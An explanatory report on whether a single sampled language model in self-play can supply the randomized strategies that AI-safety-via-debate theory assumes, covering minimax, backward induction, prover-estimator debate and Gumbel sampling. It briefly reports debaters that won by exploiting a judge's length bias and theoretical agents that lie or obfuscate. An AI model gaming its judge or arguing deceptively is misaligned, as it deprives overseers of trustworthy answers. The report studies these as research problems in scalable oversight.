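# Whether one sampled language model can play the mixed strategies that debate theory assumes

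## What is a debate game, and what are pure, mixed and behavioral strategies?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training makes the debaters more likely to argue in ways that win. The hope is that such a judge can still get good answers from stronger debaters, because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

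The theoretical case for debate concerns its equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theory generally allows players to randomize their strategies. In practice, both debaters are usually the same language model, which picks its words partly at random. It isn't obvious whether this is the kind of randomness the theory requires, and the terms below are needed to examine that question.

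### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. Each debater tries to maximize its own probability of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

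The last step makes the game zero-sum. The running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two motivated opponents chose to argue about, not every consideration for and against every destination.

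Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it does hold, they hope that in all Nash equilibria (defined below) both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, but they have not proved this. They do prove that in an idealized version, with a fast algorithm in place of the human judge, optimal play gives the correct answer to every problem in the class PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

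Later theory also defines success at equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a debate protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium of the game it induces, the answering debater is right on almost all questions. Such a guarantee covers only debaters at equilibrium, so it matters a good deal whether a real model can play an equilibrium strategy.

### One model on both sides

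Debate is a training method first. Once training is over, Irving and colleagues note, one can stop after the debaters state their answers and skip the argument. To train the debaters they suggest self-play, in which a model learns from games between copies of itself, as earlier systems did for Go and chess. Self-play also keeps the sides evenly matched. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, Alice might get away with lies that Bob could not refute, and using the same weights for both removes that gap in ability. (A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behavior.)

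Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) followed this advice in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate reading-comprehension questions against a copy of itself. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

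Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent experiment at Google DeepMind with a far stronger model, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A single model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes the solution. Only the prompts distinguish the two players, and the part of the prompt that assigns the side is called the role label. Each player also writes private reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. If a share r of the judge's votes goes to Alice, Alice earns r and Bob earns 1 − r. These rewards sum to one instead of zero, which does not change the equilibria, but penalties for overlong or badly formatted turns mean that the actual total is not always one. Every training step mixes games played as Alice with games played as Bob, and both update the same weights.

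Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and it declined less as training continued. But in preliminary runs without a word limit on the critic, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every game by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reviews this line of work, still lists exploitation of the judge as an open problem. That problem would remain even if the debaters played the game perfectly, and it is separate from the one this report examines.

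### Randomizing in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple game in which a player has to randomize. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes one action for every situation the player may face. Here there is only one situation, so each player has three pure strategies: rock, paper and scissors. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player samples one plan from it before play begins and then follows that plan.

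A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player gains by deviating alone. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because at least one player could always do better by switching actions. In its only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third. Every action then earns 0 on average, so neither player can gain by deviating.

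John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that this works in general. Take any zero-sum game with two players and finitely many pure strategies. Write x for a mixed strategy of the first player, y for one of the second, and u(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff. Then

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee when the opponent knows x and responds as harmfully as possible. The middle is the lowest cap the second player can put on the first player's payoff. By the theorem, both equal v, the value of the game, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. This equality depends on randomization. With only pure strategies in rock-paper-scissors, the first player can guarantee only −1, since an opponent who knows the first player will play rock plays paper, and the second player can hold the first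 only to +1. Any equilibrium strategy in such a game also guarantees its player the value, whatever the opponent does.

Knowing the opponent's strategy, in this sense, means knowing the probability of each action, but not which action the opponent has drawn this time. If you play rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, an opponent who knows those probabilities gains no advantage from them, but could win by playing paper if they also knew you were about to play rock.

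Real players miss the equilibrium by some margin, and exploitability measures the margin. It is the amount by which a strategy's payoff falls below the value when the opponent responds as well as possible:

exploitability of x = v − min over y of u(x, y).

Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses 0.25 per game on average to an opponent who always plays paper, so the exploitability of this strategy is 0.25. The exploitability of always playing rock is 1. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), a paper on games with hidden information, defines the same quantity from the opponent's side, as the amount a fully rational opponent can win above the game's value.

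A strategy with zero exploitability is safe, but it won't necessarily win much. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) points out that an equilibrium strategy gives up whatever extra a tailored response would have earned against a weak opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy earns 0 on average, while paper earns 1.

### A debate of two turns

Debates unfold over time, which gives players a second way to randomize. Suppose Alice names a destination, either Alaska or Bali. Bob reads her choice and either proposes a rival destination or points out a flaw. The judge then sides with Alice unless she named Bali and Bob pointed out a flaw. Alice's payoff is 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses.

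Alice has two pure strategies. Bob has four, because a complete plan must specify a reply to Alaska and a reply to Bali, even though he will need only one. Alice can guarantee a win by naming Alaska, so the value is 1 and this debate requires no randomness (the next section covers which debates do). Her strategy can still be exploitable. If she names Alaska with probability 0.9 and Bali with probability 0.1, Bob can win a tenth of the time by answering Bali with the flaw, so her exploitability is 0.1.

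Bob could toss one coin before the debate to choose between two whole plans, "rival, whatever Alice names" and "flaw, whatever Alice names". Randomizing over whole plans in this way is a mixed strategy. Or Bob could wait to see what Alice names and toss a coin then. This is a behavioral strategy, a rule that gives a separate probability distribution over actions for each situation, from which the player draws independently on arriving there. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in their course slides *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, describe it as an "independent coin toss" at every such point.

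Under the first method, Bob's replies to Alaska and Bali always match, while under the second they match only half the time. But Alice names just one place per debate, and under either method Bob replies with a rival half the time and a flaw half the time, so nobody watching a debate could tell which method he used. Kuhn's theorem, which a later section covers, gives a condition under which this also holds for longer games.

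### Hidden moves and lost memories

The "situations" in these definitions are, more precisely, information sets. An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action, and strategies assign actions to information sets. For example, if Bob had to write a reply before seeing Alice's answer, the positions after "Alaska" and "Bali" would belong to the same information set. Bob could not act differently in them, so he would have two pure strategies instead of four.

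Perfect information and perfect recall are both defined in terms of information sets, and their names are easy to confuse. A game has perfect information if every player sees all earlier moves when choosing, so that each information set contains a single position. A player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it has observed or which actions it has taken. More exactly, if two positions lie in the same information set of a player, that player must have passed through the same information sets of its own and taken the same actions there to reach either position.

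Games often have perfect recall without perfect information. In the debates that Arnesen and colleagues ran, each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then wrote a second speech with both openings in view. Information is imperfect because the openings are hidden at first, but the rules don't require either debater to forget anything.

A game can have perfect information without perfect recall only in a loose sense. Suppose a person in a long public debate hears every statement but, by the fortieth, has forgotten what he conceded in the third. The rules hid nothing from him, yet he lacks perfect recall. If a theorist includes his forgetting in the formal game, the positions he confuses go into one information set, and the game no longer has perfect information. Under the formal definitions, every game of perfect information is therefore also a game of perfect recall,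 as Leyton-Brown and Wright point out in *Imperfect Information Extensive Form Games*. The loose sense still matters because "the debater can see the whole transcript" and "the debater remembers everything it did" are separate claims about a real system.

Irving and colleagues give two reasons for speaking of Nash equilibria rather than just optimal play. One is that they also consider debates with simultaneous turns. The other is that a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information.

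### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses its weights and the context, which is all the text so far, including the prompt, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling program then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the context. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the model's turn. The probability of a whole statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

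Temperature is a number that divides the scores before the formula turns them into probabilities. Lowering it concentrates the choice on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads the choice out. If a debater's first token is "Alaska" with probability 0.6 and "Bali" with probability 0.4 at temperature 1, the probabilities become about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. The seed is the random input that, together with the weights and the context, determines everything the sampler outputs, so someone who knows all three can work out the draw in advance.

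*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy in the usual way for reinforcement learning, as a mapping from the history so far to a distribution over the next action. A language model is a policy in this sense, with the context as the history and the next token as the action.

Sampling from a language model resembles playing a mixed strategy, but a player with a mixed strategy draws a complete plan before the first word, while the model draws one token at a time and never has a complete plan. The first question is whether this token-by-token sampling is the kind of randomization that debate theory assumes. The second is whether one model can supply that randomization for both players in self-play, with one set of weights and only a role label to indicate its side. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies for players with opposite interests.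 The two strategies may have to differ, and each player's draws must stay unpredictable to the other.

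## When does a debate require its players to randomize?

Debaters do not need to randomize if they take turns, see every earlier statement, and have only finitely many statements to choose from. In such a debate, each side has a pure strategy that does as well as any mixed one. Simultaneous turns, hidden information and limited models can each change this. Most published theorems about debate also don't require debaters to randomize, but some do.

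### Solving a debate from the end

Game theorists call the argument for pure strategies backward induction, because it starts with the last statement and works toward the first. Suppose the debate has a fixed number of turns and a maximum length for each statement, and the judge follows a rule that both debaters know. Bob speaks last and can see everything said before, so he knows which of his possible statements would win, and he makes one of those if there are any. Alice speaks just before him. She can work out how he would respond to each of her possible statements, so she can pick the best one. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the opening statement.

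More formally, let h be the debate so far, and let V(h) be Alice's probability of winning from there if both sides play as well as possible. For a finished debate, V(h) is 1 if the judge sides with Alice and 0 otherwise. For an unfinished one,

V(h) = max over s of V(h, s) if Alice speaks next,

V(h) = min over s of V(h, s) if Bob speaks next,

where s is a possible statement and (h, s) is the debate with that statement added. Alice's pure strategy is to make a statement that attains the maximum whenever she speaks. If she does this, V never falls, whatever Bob says, so she wins with at least the probability that V had at the start. Bob's corresponding strategy holds her to the same number, which is therefore the value of the game.

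Randomizing cannot improve on this. A random choice between statements earns the average of their values, which is never more than the value of the best one. If two statements are equally good, any mix of them is also optimal. But a debater who sometimes makes a worse statement does worse on average, as Alice did in the last section when she named Bali a tenth of the time. Random sampling therefore can't help a language model in this kind of debate, and it may hurt.

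The argument also works if the judge is random, as long as the debaters know the probabilities. Suppose that when Alice names Alaska, she wins with probability 0.8 if Bob proposes a rival and 0.7 if he points out a flaw. When she names Bali, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. Bob should point out the flaw in both cases, so Alice should name Alaska, which gives her a 0.7 chance of winning instead of 0.2. Neither debater needs to randomize, even though the judge's decision is uncertain.

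If a judge interrupts with random questions, V(h) at an interruption is the average of the values that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, similarly suggest treating such a judge as a "chance" player with a fixed strategy. The debaters can also average over the judge's possible habits if they are equally unsure about them and neither learns anything about them in private.

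Irving and colleagues' result about PSPACE rests on the same structure. If H is the fast algorithm that stands in for the judge, Alice can win a debate of two statements about a question q exactly when

there exists x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, she has a statement x that makes H side with her whatever reply y Bob gives. Longer debates alternate "there exists" and "for all" more times. These phrases are the maximum and minimum above, applied to results that are always 0 or 1, so optimal play in the theorem needs no probabilities.

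Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, uses backward induction to analyze a debate among any number of AI agents. The agents all know which of two possible answers to a question is correct. They answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. If they disagree, they present evidence over many rounds, and a person then picks one of the answers. Each agent mainly wants the person to select it, and the person selects at random among the agents that gave the winning answer. In one version the agents also slightly prefer the person to be wrong, but the truth is slightly easier to support, so it wins ties.

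Sornwanee proves that in this version every agent tells the truth if the number of agents is even and lies if it is odd. With two agents, both tell the truth, because if the first lied, the second could tell the truth and be the only agent with the winning answer. With three agents, all of them lie. If the first two give one true answer and one false one, the third has a one-half chance of selection either way, so its slight preference for error makes it lie. The second agent can foresee this and lies if the first told the truth, so the first does better by lying too.

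The solution here is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the strategies remain an equilibrium from every position onward, including positions the players never reach. All the agents use pure strategies, and the only random step is the person's choice among agents who agree. The game isn't zero-sum, since all the agents gain a little when the person is wrong. Backward induction therefore doesn't require a zero-sum game, and it also doesn't guarantee honesty.

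### What breaks the induction

When debaters speak simultaneously, each must choose a statement without knowing what the other is saying, even though the best choice depends on it. One can still work backward by treating each simultaneous turn as a small game and replacing it with its minimax value. But optimal play in that small game may be mixed, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Hidden information causes a deeper problem. Suppose Alice has read a document that Bob hasn't. Bob's information set then contains several positions, one for each thing the document might say, and the best reply in one may be a poor reply in another. To choose a reply, he needs to know how likely each position is. That depends on what Alice would have said earlier in each case, which a calculation that works backward from the end has not yet determined when it reaches Bob's reply. Alice may also need to randomize so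 that her statements don't reveal what she knows, much as a poker player bluffs with some weak hands and not others.

Debaters need to randomize only if they hide something from each other. If both have read a story that the judge can't see, backward induction still works, because the judge isn't one of the players. Private reasoning doesn't require randomizing either if it has no effect on the verdict and contains no private facts about the question or the judge, because Bob's best reply is then the same whatever Alice wrote to herself.

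The imperfect information that Irving and colleagues attribute to limited capacity is harder to see in the rules of a debate. Backward induction chooses the best statement separately at every position, but a model uses the same weights for all positions and may not be able to tell them all apart. If two debates leave it in nearly the same internal state, it has to treat them alike, even though its input includes the text that distinguishes them.

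A model may also be unable to compute the right move even when it can tell positions apart. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example in which a liar claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. The liar divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that a factor exists, but nobody knows a fast way to find it. The challenger therefore knows that the argument is wrong but not which interval claim is false. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

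The challenger can pick subclaims at random. If the liar makes q subclaims in each of d rounds, and one subclaim per round is false, this finds the flaw with probability 1/q^d. With 4 subclaims and 3 rounds, that is 1 in 64. A predictable habit, such as always challenging the first interval, could do even worse against a liar who knew the factors and could arrange the intervals accordingly. So random choices may help the challenger even though every statement in the debate is visible.

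### A rebuttal game

A small game shows how much randomizing can help. A liar supports a false answer with one of two flawed arguments, L1 or L2. The honest side must choose one rebuttal, R1 or R2, before it hears the argument. R1 defeats L1 and persuades the judge half the time against L2. R2 defeats only L2.

| | Liar uses L1 | Liar uses L2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest side prepares R1** | 1 | 0.5 |
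| **Honest side prepares R2** | 0 | 1 |

If the honest side always prepares R1, the liar can hold it to 0.5 by using L2. If it always prepares R2, the liar can win every time by using L1. So the honest side can guarantee itself at most 0.5 with a pure strategy.

Now suppose the honest side prepares R1 with probability p and R2 otherwise. Its probability of winning is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p against L1,

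p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.5p against L2.

The first number rises with p and the second falls, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal. Solving p = 1 − 0.5p gives p = 2/3, and the honest side then wins with probability 2/3 against either argument.

The liar can keep the honest side from doing any better. If the liar uses L1 with probability q, the honest side wins with probability 0.5 + 0.5q using R1 and 1 − q using R2. Both probabilities equal 2/3 when q = 1/3. The value of the game is therefore 2/3, and playing a pure strategy lowers a player's guaranteed chance of winning by at least 1/6.

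It isn't enough for the honest side to be random in some way. If it tosses a fair coin between R1 and R2, the liar can use L1 and hold it to 0.5, the same as if it had always prepared R1. The realized draw must also stay secret. A liar who can see which rebuttal the honest side has drawn will answer R1 with L2 and R2 with L1. With the supposedly optimal mix, the honest side then wins only 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3 of the time, which is worse than if it had never randomized. (Whether shared weights could reveal a draw in this way is a question for a later section.)

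If the honest side speaks after the liar, it can answer L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 and win with certainty, so it doesn't need to randomize. Changing the order of the turns raises its guarantee from 2/3 to 1, which no randomization could have done.

But this only works if the honest side can use what its opponent said. A model that speaks second but can't distinguish L1 from L2 has to treat both the same way. The original table still applies, so the model can guarantee 2/3 by mixing and 0.5 without mixing.

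### Simultaneous answers followed by arguments

In Kovařík and Carey's model of debate, both debaters see the question and the true state of the world. They choose their answers simultaneously and then take turns arguing. Once the answers are revealed, the rest of the debate is a game of perfect information, which backward induction can solve. Solving it for each pair of answers gives a table with one number per pair, like the one for the rebuttal game.

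Optimal answers may therefore be mixed, and the model allows for this. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting in the strict sense only if every dialogue that any equilibrium strategy can produce leads to a correct answer. A debate fails this test if an equilibrium strategy gives a false answer with even a small probability and that answer can win.

Feature debate is a simple case in which the world is a list of numbers. Each argument reveals one number to the judge, who uses the revealed numbers to estimate some quantity. A debater does well if its answer is closer than its opponent's to the judge's final estimate. Whoever argues last usually has an advantage. So if both debaters argue optimally, the estimate ends at the lower end of some interval when the debater pushing it down argues last, and at the upper end when the other debater does.

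If the organizer decides at random who argues first, a pure strategy is enough, because every answer inside this interval is optimal whatever the opponent answers, and answers outside it only lose. If the order is fixed and both answers are inside the interval, the debater who argues last gains the distance between them. That debater therefore does best by differing from its opponent, while the opponent does best by matching it. Kovařík and Carey observe in a footnote that the debater who argues last then "flips a coin" between the two ends of the interval.

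If the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.8, the coin gives the last debater an average gain of 0.2 against any answer inside it. For example, an opponent who answers 0.5 is 0.1 away from one end and 0.3 from the other. No single answer guarantees the last debater more than 0, since the opponent might give the same one. The opponent doesn't need a coin, because answering 0.6 limits its loss to 0.2.

The rules create the need for mixing here. When the organizer tosses a coin to decide the order, the debater doesn't need to randomize. If the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, the order doesn't affect the final estimate, so the interval shrinks to a single point and both debaters should give that answer.

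### Theorems with deterministic debaters

Some later work rules out randomization by definition. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a debate protocol as a judge and two deterministic strategies, one for an honest debater on each side. The side with the correct answer must win against every possible sequence of opposing statements. Randomizing doesn't help an opponent, because it only selects among those sequences.

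Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how little of a debate the judge has to read. In one protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They estimate that about 20 queries are enough for an input of a million bits, with each query reading one bit of the input or the debate. They also consider a judge who chooses at random what to read, but they keep the debaters deterministic. Choosing at random helps even the judge only a little. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, a deterministic judge needs at least log n queries, and a random judge who errs at most a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 (with logarithms to base 2).

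An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), allows a wider class of strategies. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less. The strategies are all oracle Turing machines, which are idealized computer programs that can consult a black box representing human judgment.

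If the black box always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest debaters need no random bits. In the simplest protocol, an honest Alice writes out the true record of the computation. An honest Bob runs the computation himself and, if Alice's record is false, points to an error in it. The proofs show that the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing time.

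### A coin that neither debater controls

Human judgment isn't always so consistent. A person might call a study flawed on three occasions out of four, or three reviewers in four might do so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) model this by making the black box random. A computation that consults it can then go in different directions, and something has to decide which one the debate follows. Their protocol does this one bit at a time:

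1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit is 1.
2. Each side supplies a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's number.
3. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is at most p, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks p is wrong, and the judge then samples human judgment to check it.

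Here an honest debater must randomize. If its number is uniformly random and independent of everything else, then so is the sum, whatever the opponent supplies. But if the honest debater always supplies 0.3 and p is 0.5, the opponent can supply 0.7 to make the result 0 and the bit 1, or 0.4 to make the result 0.7 and the bit 0. The opponent can therefore steer the whole computation without misstating a probability.

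The proofs for both sides use these uniform draws to show that the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. Honest debaters also sample human judgment many times to estimate the probabilities, but the black box provides that randomness. Their own random draws matter only in the second step, where the players move simultaneously and backward induction fails.

The debaters don't have to generate the random numbers themselves, however. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) also used Lean, a programming language for computer-verifiable proofs, to check their main result on random judgments. In that version, an outside source supplies the random numbers. If designers of a real debate can use such a source, they don't have to rely on a language model to produce a number that its opponent can't predict.

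### Why the prover must be fixed first

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents a protocol that responds to the problem of the hidden factor. Alice, the prover, answers a question and divides her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that the subclaims are true. Alice says whether his estimate for the current claim is too high or too low, and she chooses which subclaim to examine next. A human makes a judgment at the last step.

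If Bob knows that one of q subclaims is false but not which one, he can give each a probability of 1 − 1/q of being true instead of challenging one at random. Alice can gain only by finding a subclaim where she can predict whether his estimate is too high or too low. The protocol, not Bob, makes random draws from his stated probabilities, using a trusted source of randomness. His probabilities are therefore part of what he says rather than a description of how often he says different things.

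Each player's strategies form a finite set of functions that take the debate so far and return a message. The paper suggests that such a set could contain all language models of a given architecture and size. Its main result about equilibria uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, sees that strategy and responds as well as possible. The leader chooses with this response in mind. In a zero-sum game with finite strategy sets A for the leader and B for the follower, the leader's payoff is

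max over a in A of min over b in B of u(a, b).

This is the left side of the minimax theorem, with a choice from A replacing the mixed strategy. A finite set always contains a best choice, so a pure Stackelberg equilibrium always exists, while a pure Nash equilibrium may not. But a leader who can't mix may get less than the value of the game. In the rebuttal game, an honest leader gets 0.5 if it must commit to one rebuttal and 2/3 if it can commit to probabilities.

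The prover leads in prover-estimator debate because of the two parts of the main theorem. Completeness is the guarantee that, under suitable conditions, some honest prover earns a good payoff against every estimator, however powerful. Soundness means that for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's payoff according to how often the prover answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover.

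The proof that such an estimator exists constructs one for a particular prover. The procedure starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. It then looks for a test, computed with the help of the prover's strategy, that can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth. Each time it finds one, it adjusts the probabilities and looks again. After a limited number of adjustments no such test remains, so this prover can't reliably find an error to exploit.

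The resulting estimator contains the prover's strategy, so a different prover may need a different estimator. If the estimator had to commit first, the prover could switch to a strategy that the estimator was not built to withstand. The procedure also requires the true answers, so nobody can run it on hard questions. The procedure proves that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find one by other means.

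The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem's definition of stability. Under the corrected definition, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of individual subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If the prover can answer its own subclaims and its argument is stable on almost all questions, then in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the prover, it answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a small error tolerance.

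Neither player needs random bits in the proofs. The honest prover always examines the subclaim where the estimator is furthest from the truth, and the estimator computes its probabilities with a fixed circuit. But the soundness half assumes that the prover is one fixed function. A language model with a fixed seed fits this description, but one with a new seed for each debate amounts to a random choice among many functions. The theorem may well extend to that case, but the paper doesn't show this.

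### Which guarantees depend on mixing

Only two of these results require a debater to randomize: the choice of answers in feature debate when the order of arguments is fixed, and doubly-efficient debate with random judgments when there is no outside source of randomness. In both cases, designers can remove this requirement by doing the randomizing themselves. The other guarantees hold with pure strategies, so they would still hold for a language model that couldn't randomize, provided it could find the right moves.

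That proviso is hard to meet. Designers can remove simultaneous turns, such as the opening speeches in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, by letting one debater speak first, and they can show both debaters the same documents. But no real model can work through every possible continuation of a debate in ordinary language, or store a separate best reply for each one. Limited capacity is therefore the main reason mixing may still matter in debates between language models, even when the rules alone would not require it.

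## Is sampling from a fixed model a mixed strategy or a behavioral one?

Sampling from a fixed model is both a behavioral and a mixed strategy. A language model with fixed weights that samples its words plays a behavioral strategy by definition. Drawing all of its random numbers before the debate would turn it into a deterministic player picked at random, which is a mixed strategy. Any given debate is equally likely under either description.

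Debate theory also depends on the reverse. Its equilibrium may be a mixture of complete plans, so a player that chooses as it goes along must be able to reproduce that mixture. By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can.

### The model as a function

Let i be the role label, Alice or Bob. Let h be the history in the model's context when its turn comes: the question, the public statements so far, and any private reasoning of its own that the context still holds. A statement s is a string of tokens w1, w2, …, wn, where the last token marks the end of the turn. The model produces s with probability

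π(s | i, h) = p(w1 | i, h) × p(w2 | i, h, w1) × … × p(wn | i, h, w1, …, wn−1).

Suppose a debater begins with "Passports" with probability 0.2, continues with "take" with probability 0.5 and "weeks" with probability 0.6, and then ends its turn with probability 0.9. The whole statement has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.054. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, also write the probability of a string as a product of one factor for each token and one for the end marker.

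Sampling from a fixed model meets the definition of a behavioral strategy. Once the role label is fixed, π is a policy, as defined earlier, and Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, call any such function a strategy. The weights don't change during the debate, so two positions that put the same text in the context get the same distribution, as positions in one information set must. The program uses fresh random numbers for every token, so each draw depends on earlier ones only through the text they produced.

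It makes no difference whether we count tokens or statements as the actions. If tokens are the actions, the debater chooses them one at a time, and each stays in the context, so later choices can depend on it. Multiplying the probabilities of a statement's tokens, each given the context before it, gives the probability of the statement.

Private reasoning adds one step. If the model writes some reasoning r before it speaks, the probability of the public statement is a sum over everything it might have written:

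π(s | i, h) = sum over r of π(r | i, h) × π(s | i, h, r).

Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the model's reasoning favors attacking the opponent's source. The model then makes the attack with probability 0.9 if its reasoning favors it and 0.1 if not. The opponent sees the attack with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

A model could use its private reasoning to pick a complete plan at the start and then follow it. This would be a mixed strategy in the most literal sense, as long as the plan stayed in the context for later turns.

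### Drawing the noise before the debate

In *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020) compare a mixed strategy to a single roll of the dice and a behavioral one to a new roll at every move.

The random numbers a sampler uses at each move usually come from a computer program that starts from a seed. If someone fixes the seed before the debate, the model has exactly one response to every history it might face, so it plays a pure strategy. Choosing the seed at random means choosing one of these pure strategies at random, which is a mixed strategy.

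The Gumbel-max trick makes this easier to see. It is a way of sampling from a language model that keeps the random part separate from the model's own calculations. For each token it works as follows:

1. The model computes its usual score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. For each of those tokens, the program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes g = −log(−log u). This g is the token's noise, and its distribution is called the Gumbel distribution.
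3. The program adds each token's noise to its score.
4. It outputs the token with the highest total.

The probability that token v comes out on top is

exp(score of v) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens),

which is the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities.

To see why, we can give each token an alarm. The quantity −log u is a random waiting time with an average of 1, and dividing it by exp(score) gives the waiting time of an alarm that goes off at an average rate of exp(score). The token with the highest total is the one whose alarm goes off first, and the chance that a given alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

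Suppose "Alaska" has a score of 0.405 and "Bali" a score of 0, so the formula gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the noise is −0.2 for Alaska and 0.5 for Bali, the totals are 0.205 and 0.5, and the debater outputs "Bali". If the noise is 1.1 for Alaska and 0.5 for Bali, it outputs "Alaska". Over many draws, it outputs "Alaska" 60% of the time.

None of the noise depends on the scores, so the program can draw it all in advance as a table with one number for each pair of position and token. The position is the number of tokens this debater has written so far, and a cap on debate length keeps the table finite. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, the text is then a deterministic function of the noise. Each table therefore defines a pure strategy, and drawing the table at random before the debate is a mixed strategy.

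Researchers already use stored noise to find out what a model would have said in other circumstances. Ravfogel and colleagues alter a model's internal workings and replay the noise behind an earlier sentence to see what the altered model would have written instead. They found that changes aimed at one feature, such as gender, also altered unrelated parts of the text.

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, change the prompt instead of the model. They start with a student's essay and draw noise that would have led the model to write exactly that essay. They then reuse the noise with a prompt that asks for a version with a different score, so that the revision stays close to the original. In game-theoretic terms, they keep one pure strategy and look up its response to a different history.

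### Why the same noise can serve every history

The table has only one row of noise for the debater's fifth token, whatever the opponent has said by then, so the model's responses to different histories are correlated. If that row has unusually high noise for "however", the debater may say "however" at that point in many debates. A behavioral strategy would draw separately for each history.

The correlation does not matter because only one of those histories can occur in any one debate. The debater writes its fifth token once, so it uses that row once. Rows for different positions are independent, so the probability that the table produces a particular series of tokens is the product of their separate probabilities, just as it is for the token-by-token sampler.

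Bob's two ways of tossing a coin in the vacation debate differed in the same way. Using separate coins spreads the probability over all four of his plans instead of two, but doesn't change the probability of any debate. *Games with Missing Information* (Strass, 2026) gives an abstract example of the same kind.

Different sampling programs also produce different mixtures. Instead of using Gumbel noise, a program could divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities, then draw a random number and choose the token whose segment contains it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that two such mechanisms can produce all the same probabilities but differ in what the model would have said in other circumstances. An opponent can't detect this difference, because it concerns debates that didn't take place.

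Using the same noise twice in one debate can make a debater's choices depend on each other. Suppose a debater chooses between two arguments with equal scores on its first turn and again on its second. With fresh noise on each turn, each of the four possible sequences has probability 1/4. If the program restarts from the same seed on each turn, the debater always repeats its first choice, so two of the sequences each have probability 1/2 and the other two never occur. An opponent who notices can predict the second argument from the first. The two debaters also need separate noise, because the theory assumes that their draws are independent.

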